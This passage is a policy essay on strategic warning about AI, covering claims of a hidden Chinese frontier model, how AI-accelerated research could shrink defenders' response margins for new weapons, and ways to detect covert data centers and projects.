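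A secret Chinese model at the frontier would probably also leave detectable signs. Training one takes many advanced chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Moonshot's dependence on rented foreign chips suggests that at least one leading developer has no large reserve in China. This is weaker evidence about the government or the military, which could give a secret project priority. R1 and K3 also showed that a small team can do more with limited hardware than outsiders expect.

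In an essay for the newsletter *ChinaTalk*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues that American fear has outrun the evidence. Tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep looking for a hidden advantage that will let China catch up. Qian examines several candidates:

- **Talent.** Some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
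- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so developers in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

Qian thinks people mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. The argument is persuasive about the pace of public models, but it does not rule out a secret model. It also does not show that a lead of several months is safe, because that depends on how quickly a government can respond.

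Opponents of regulation cite the claim that China is catching up to argue for faster AI development, and supporters of export controls cite it to argue for tighter controls. As with earlier cases of threat inflation, the claim's usefulness to these groups is a reason to check it against independent tests.

An article in *Foreign Policy*, retold by Minval, compares today's AI race with the missile gap. The comparison is imperfect because analysts then could not see most of the Soviet Union, while anyone can download and test many of China's best models. It better fits the mistakes Qian describes, since predicting China's AI from its power plants and engineers resembles predicting Soviet missiles from factory capacity.

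The article mainly criticizes Washington for watching the wrong measure. It argues that Beijing cares less about having the best model than about using AI throughout the economy, and notes that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined. Qian counts this kind of argument among the fears because it moves the contest to a field where China is strong. Widespread use could still bring economic and military advantages that a test of the best models would miss, though it is harder to measure. China aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but it is unclear what would count toward that figure.

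## Warning of weapons developed with AI-driven research

Tests of a released AI model show how capable it is, but not what a government might be doing with it in secret. A government could, for example, use AI to do much of the research for a new weapon. If that research took months instead of years, an intelligence service would have far less time to notice it.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that defense planning relies on the military developing its own systems roughly as fast as science advances, as it has so far. The pace of science determines what an adversary could build. The United States plans to keep its new missile submarines in service until late in the century, so it has to make assumptions about what science will make possible by then. The Los Alamos scientists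 expect AI to speed up science while military development stays slow, since even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

They also argue that the United States can no longer use its own research to judge what other countries might discover. For decades, every country worked from the same science with a limited number of experts, and Americans were often the first to make a breakthrough. But an AI system can try approaches that no person has thought of. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would find on a supercomputer, so in their view the only way to know is to try.

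Even before AI, a country's own research could mislead it about foreign weapons. Britain's rocket experts misjudged the V-2 because they knew only solid-fuel rockets, and its chemical weapons experts dismissed accurate reports of nerve agents that they had never worked with. AI could make this problem worse.

Jason Pruet, who co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, later made a similar case with colleagues at OpenAI, so the two papers are not independent. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in submarine detection tenfold. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of advances, before the last of the new submarines had first deployed. This is a supposition rather than a forecast, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

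### Three examples of faster science

Generous and his colleagues support their argument with three cases in which AI beat the earlier rate of progress by decades.

The best of these is protein structure. Researchers regularly compare programs' predictions of protein shapes with shapes measured in a laboratory. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold reached an accuracy that would have taken until the 2070s at that rate. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and the designers of an unfamiliar weapon would have no comparable data.

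The AI weather model FourCastNet runs about 45,000 times faster than a conventional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have taken about 23 years to provide the same gain. The Los Alamos scientists chose weather because weapons simulations involve similarly complex physics. But FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records and is reliable only in similar conditions. A country with a large archive of past weapons tests could probably use the same method to refine a familiar design. The method would be less useful for a weapon that works in conditions nobody has measured.

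Materials research is the weakest example. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that AI had predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, which would have taken 160 years to find at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year. Nobody has made most of them. In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. DeepMind had already noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. That supports the method, but it is only about 0.2% of the total, so the 160-year figure is a poor guide to how much faster anyone will get a useful new armor or stealth coating.

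### Where checking is cheap

The Los Alamos argument is strongest for problems where a computer can check an answer quickly. Generous and colleagues use the example of factoring, or splitting a large number into its prime factors. A fast method would break much of the world's encryption. They suppose that six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea a year for about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

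At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents. The AI search would be worth running even if each attempt had only about one three-millionth of the human team's chance of success. This assumes that the attempts differ and that each has some chance of success. If the model lacks a concept that the solution requires, running more attempts may not help.

The same paper lists shaped charges and the detection of undersea vehicles as problems whose solutions are easy to check, but that is more doubtful. Running a factoring method on a number shows whether it works, whereas someone has to fire a shaped charge to be sure it works, and a new sonar technique needs trials at sea.

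Pruet and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, which has so far progressed most on problems with clearly right or wrong answers, such as those in mathematics. New materials take longer to check because someone has to make and test them. AI has begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but Pruet's team knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Such superconductors could make sensitive submarine detectors practical at sea.

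Outsiders might not hear of a success for a long time. A government that found a way to break foreign codes would keep quiet. Pruet and colleagues cite the precedent of public-key cryptography, the basis of most secure communication online, which Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered and kept secret for years until others found it too.

### What could stay slow

Most weapons have to work outside a computer. Skeptics expect experiments, production and testing to limit progress however quickly AI produces designs. A simple formula, usually applied to computer programs, shows how strong this limit is:

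s = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

In this formula, a is the share of research time that AI can speed up, k is how many times faster AI makes that share, and s is the speedup of the research as a whole. If half the time is spent on physical experiments that AI cannot speed up, the research goes only about twice as fast even with k = 100. To make the research ten times faster with the same k, AI would have to speed up about 91% of the work.

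Automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments planned by software, could reduce this limit. In 2023 such a laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. A group of chemists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had made none; the software had misread some of the results.

Pruet and colleagues also quote a warning from Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI, that AI might slow science by making good predictions from flawed theories, which would let researchers keep those theories longer. Armed forces can also be slow to use new science. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet's team that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

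AI research could be an exception, since much of it takes place on computers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls increasingly automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise. The participants disagreed about how likely that was. Some thought AI would soon do the research without people, and others saw AI as one more software tool.

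### The response margin with faster research

In the invented example near the beginning, the weapons program took five years of research and three of production. The defender detected it at year 2, took one year to assess it and four to field a counter, and had one year to spare. The figures that follow are also illustrative.

Suppose AI makes the adversary's research ten times faster. Five years of research become 0.5, production still takes three years, and the weapon is ready at year 3.5. If the defender detects the program at the same stage of research, that is now year 0.2. The response margin becomes:

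M = (3.5 − 0.2) − (1 + 4) = 3.3 − 5 = −1.7 years

The defender can recover most of the loss by using AI as well. If two of the four years needed for the counter are research, AI shortens them to 0.2 years. The response then takes 3.2 years, and M is +0.1 years, or about five weeks.

If weapons research becomes s times faster, M = 3/s − 2 if the counter takes as long as before, and M = 1/s if research on the counter speeds up by the same factor.

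| Speed of the adversary's research | M, counter at the old pace | M, counter's research equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 1.5× | 0 | +0.7 |
| 2× | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10× | −1.7 | +0.1 |

The skeptics' limit is therefore only partly reassuring. In this example, speeding up research by a factor of one and a half uses up the whole margin, while going from twice as fast to ten times as fast takes away only another 1.2 years. The example starts with a thin margin, however, and a country that began with five years to spare would still have some left.

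Faster research does not shorten the warning time for a country that detects weapons programs only after the research stage. If a country first detects a program by its factory, and the weapon is ready three years later, the country has three years' warning whether the research took five years or five months. Countries that now get early warning from scientific papers, purchases and people have the most to lose.

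A weapon made only of software, such as a tool for breaking into power grids, has almost no production stage. If its research takes 0.5 years and the defender detects it 0.2 years in, the warning time is 0.3 years, or less than four months. An assessment that takes a year would end long after the weapon was ready. If the counter is also software, and AI cuts the time needed to develop it from two years to 0.2, leaders would have 0.1 years, about five weeks, to assess the evidence and decide.

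### What analysts could watch

The table lists eight possible indicators. The timings are rough judgments, because nobody has yet found a weapons program of this kind.

| Indicator | What it suggests | How early | How to hide it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and electricity | Capacity for AI research on a large scale | During construction, before research starts | Small or underground sites, private generators, commercial data centers | Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
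| Chip flows | Who is acquiring that capacity | Months before use | Smuggling, front companies, renting chips abroad | Commercial demand |
| Researchers who stop publishing | A field may have become secret | Early in research | Have them keep publishing minor papers | Company secrecy, a new job |
| Automated laboratories | Ability to run many physical experiments | Middle of research | Use a drug or battery company's laboratory | Drug and battery research |
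| Special materials | A move from design to construction | Around the start of production | Small orders through middlemen | Civilian industry |
| Test activity | A working prototype | Late, but usually before fielding | Test indoors or between satellite passes | Space launches, earthquakes |
| Insiders | What the work is for | At any stage, but only by luck | Small teams, surveillance, AI in place of staff | Error, invention, a grudge |
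| Incidents | A capability that already works | Very late | Blame criminals, delete records | Accidents, ordinary crime |

The earliest indicators are the least specific. A large data center could be used to design missiles, but most run something like a chatbot. Several indicators together help less than they seem to, because chips, electricity and cooling equipment all confirm that the same data center exists without revealing its purpose.

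Silence from researchers has also become harder to interpret. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a Noahpinion blog essay, points out that OpenAI published the design and training method of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings on how models improve with computing power in 2022. American companies have since become much more secretive for commercial reasons. An analyst who assumed that every AI researcher who stopped publishing had joined a weapons program would repeat the German mistake about American chemistry journals. Silence would be stronger evidence of a weapons program in a field with little commercial value, such as the physics of detonation.

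Chip smuggling is a similarly ambiguous warning sign. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington research institute, finds that large volumes of AI chips are probably entering China illegally and that detailed data on the trade are hard to collect. Most buyers are probably companies that want to train or run ordinary models and cannot buy the chips legally.

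### How soon a covert AI project would come to light

Published studies give much better estimates of how large a hidden AI project could be than of how long it could stay hidden. Most are about whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development, but the same methods would apply to a secret weapons project that needs a data center.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what sizes of data center a satellite could find. It measures size as the equivalent number of H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

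| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, rare on so small a building | High if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Low |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Almost none |

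The 10 MW limit comes from one open study, in which software recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate does not account for concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out.

Electricity records are not much more specific. One estimate, which probably leaves out many Chinese sites, puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw a steady load. A hidden site might not use the grid at all. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. The amount of work chips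 do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continues, the same computing power will need less than 10 MW in about five and a half years.

Counting chips gives an upper limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder can also be traced, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

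A large secret AI project would be hard to hide. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has studied secret projects as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. A comment in *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the supporting research, gives the group's median estimate of a secret project's computing power as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for detection. At about 1 kilowatt each, these would draw 1,500 MW, the equivalent of 150 sites of 10 MW. If each site had an independent 1% chance of exposure a year, the project would have about a 22% chance of staying hidden for one year and a 5% chance for two.

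A weapons project may need far fewer chips than that. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and the research requires relatively few chips. A team that used an existing model to design a weapon might need even fewer, since it would not need chips to train a model.

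The fastest published detection time applies to sites that inspectors already know about. Training a large model makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces a regular rhythm in a data center's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when the operator claims only to be running finished models. In the paper's test, this method caught most disguised training runs within a day. The best disguise went undetected for a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing power to train an equally good model. The meter would not catch a weapons team that was running a finished model, because the operator had already declared that the site runs finished models.

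*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater data center large enough to train a leading AI model is technically feasible and might escape detection once it was running. The main difficulty is that large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Satellites would be most likely to detect such a center during construction or maintenance, by monitoring cable-laying ships and the yards that build the parts. Outsiders likewise found the Chinese silo fields during construction.

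None of this gives a number of months for D, the date of detection, in the most important case. Nuclear history offers limited help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But the public would not know about a weapons effort that stayed secret, and a design project on a computer produces no signal like a nuclear explosion, which instruments around the world can record.

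### Looking for the weapons first

Generous and colleagues want the national laboratories to run an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing center where AI agents would search for new weapons and for weaknesses in American defenses. Leaders would learn from its discoveries what an adversary might find. Generous and colleagues call it a reasonable guess that other countries are running such searches or soon will be, but they cite no such program. Their own laboratory would also be a likely recipient of the funding.

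This is close to DARPA's original idea of avoiding surprise by being first, and it has the same gap in coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 weaknesses, all equally hard to find, and each country's search finds 100 of them at random. On average, the home search would find only 10 of the adversary's 100. The overlap would be larger if both countries used similar models, which is plausible because such models train on much of the same data. Home research would then still be a fair guide to what others can discover, contrary to the Los Alamos argument.

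The search could also create the danger it is meant to detect. Someone could steal its discoveries, and an adversary that learned of the center would have good reason to see it as a weapons program. During the Cold War, Soviet officials were ready to believe that the United States still had a biological weapons program after it had ended. The proposal makes the most sense for problems like codebreaking, where AI can easily check its answers and the defender can fix a weakness without building a weapon.

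Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest a smaller exercise in which teams of scientists and engineers build prototypes under the constraints that a rival faces. Such a team might have realized that a country short of advanced chips would write software to suit the chips it had, as DeepSeek did. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that participants who do not know the rival well will assume it thinks as they do, an error known as mirror-imaging.

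### Evaluators and insiders

Evaluators who work inside AI companies can see what a model does before its release, which gives a government earlier warning of what AI makes possible. Because foreign models lag behind, the government may have some months before they can do the same. These evaluators provide no direct information about foreign laboratories, which would not admit them.

Self-reporting by companies does not replace outside oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers. But the US government may not have enough people to provide that oversight. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. The survey measures opinion and was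 supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Still, many of the respondents had worked in government and were in a position to know.

Insiders remain the best source on what a project is for, as Pasechnik was on Biopreparat. If each of n people has a chance q of revealing a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1% a year, a project with 300 people has a 95% chance of exposure within a year, while one with 30 people has a 26% chance.

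AI could reduce n by doing the work of most of the staff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one. People on a secret project resent the isolation and interrogations, and some eventually want to leave. AI systems do not go home or defect, although someone could still steal their records.

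Both the UN brief and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommend protection or secure channels for whistleblowers. These are cheap and would work best in countries where an insider can expect a fair hearing. In a dictatorship, an insider would need a way to reach a foreign government without the police noticing, and AI may make electronic contact riskier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that old methods such as dead drops, where one person leaves a package for another to collect, will become more useful again. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. These might deter recruits, but they could also make an honest insider suspect that a whistleblower channel is a trap.

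### AI tools for analysts

AI can read far more reports and papers than any team of analysts. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement. He expected "AI co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He gave no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI-written reports are as accurate as human-written ones.

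*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. It attributes this to a shortage of consistent data on rare events and the difficulty of modeling individual leaders' decisions. Models have improved since then, but neither problem stems mainly from model quality.

The company Rhombus Power is said to have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but one correct warning means little without a count of the false ones. An American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. According to *The Economist*, when it rated an attack as highly likely, one followed about 70% of the time. That is a good result, but the system could learn from years of frequent attacks in Afghanistan, while an unfamiliar weapon has no past cases to learn from.

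Balakrishnan and colleagues think AI is more promising for tracking known indicators and for working out what might happen after a shock. Langan Riekhof and Lin add that it can rerun in minutes wargames that would take people weeks. These uses could help leaders assess events faster. The gain would disappear if every agency relied on the same model, because its mistakes, repeated across agencies, would look like agreement between independent analysts, much as Curveball's story did.

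### Faster assessments and prepared responses

Net assessment was designed for competitions that change over decades. If research went ten times faster, a yearly assessment would have to cover as much science as a decade produces now. In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan apply Andrew Marshall's thinking to AI. They recommend looking for lasting advantages, such as a better ability to test AI systems, instead of matching a rival's every move.

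Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that an assessment could track: how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously, and how long its government would need to turn that capacity to a national purpose once it decided to. The second measure matters because a country with many scattered commercial data centers may be slower in a crisis than one with fewer that the state can commandeer. Both measures would need frequent updates. The habits of military organizations, which Marshall considered just as important, change slowly, so an office would gain little by reassessing them every month.

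Frequent updates also produce more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a 5% chance each year that some country will begin a covert attempt to build nuclear weapons. If a monitoring office looks for such attempts once a year, catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, about a third of its alarms will be real. If it looks every month with the same 10% rate of false alarms, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without an attempt rises to 72%. An office that updates monthly therefore needs stronger evidence for each alarm, and waiting for that evidence uses up some of the time gained by updating more often.

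Prepared responses help even when detection is late. In the illustrative case with research ten times faster, cutting the time for assessment and decision from one year to three months improves the margin from −1.7 to about −0.95 years. If research on the counter is equally fast, the same cut improves the margin from +0.1 to +0.85 years. The practitioners in the survey named speed of response as the most significant gap in defending against AI threats.

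Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend rehearsing such plans and giving policymakers an official contrarian, whose job is to make them prepare for events they consider unlikely. They also want reviews after a surprise to examine why leaders ignored warnings, as well as why analysts failed to give them. Measures that work against many threats, such as stockpiles and factories that can quickly produce treatments for a new germ or poison, are a safer investment than a plan for a specific weapon, which is useless if a different weapon appears.

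Quantum computers that could break today's encryption are a good example of a threat to prepare for early, because most experts expect them but cannot say when they will arrive. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them later. Agencies can list the secrets this would expose and start replacing the encryption without waiting for evidence that anyone has built such a computer.
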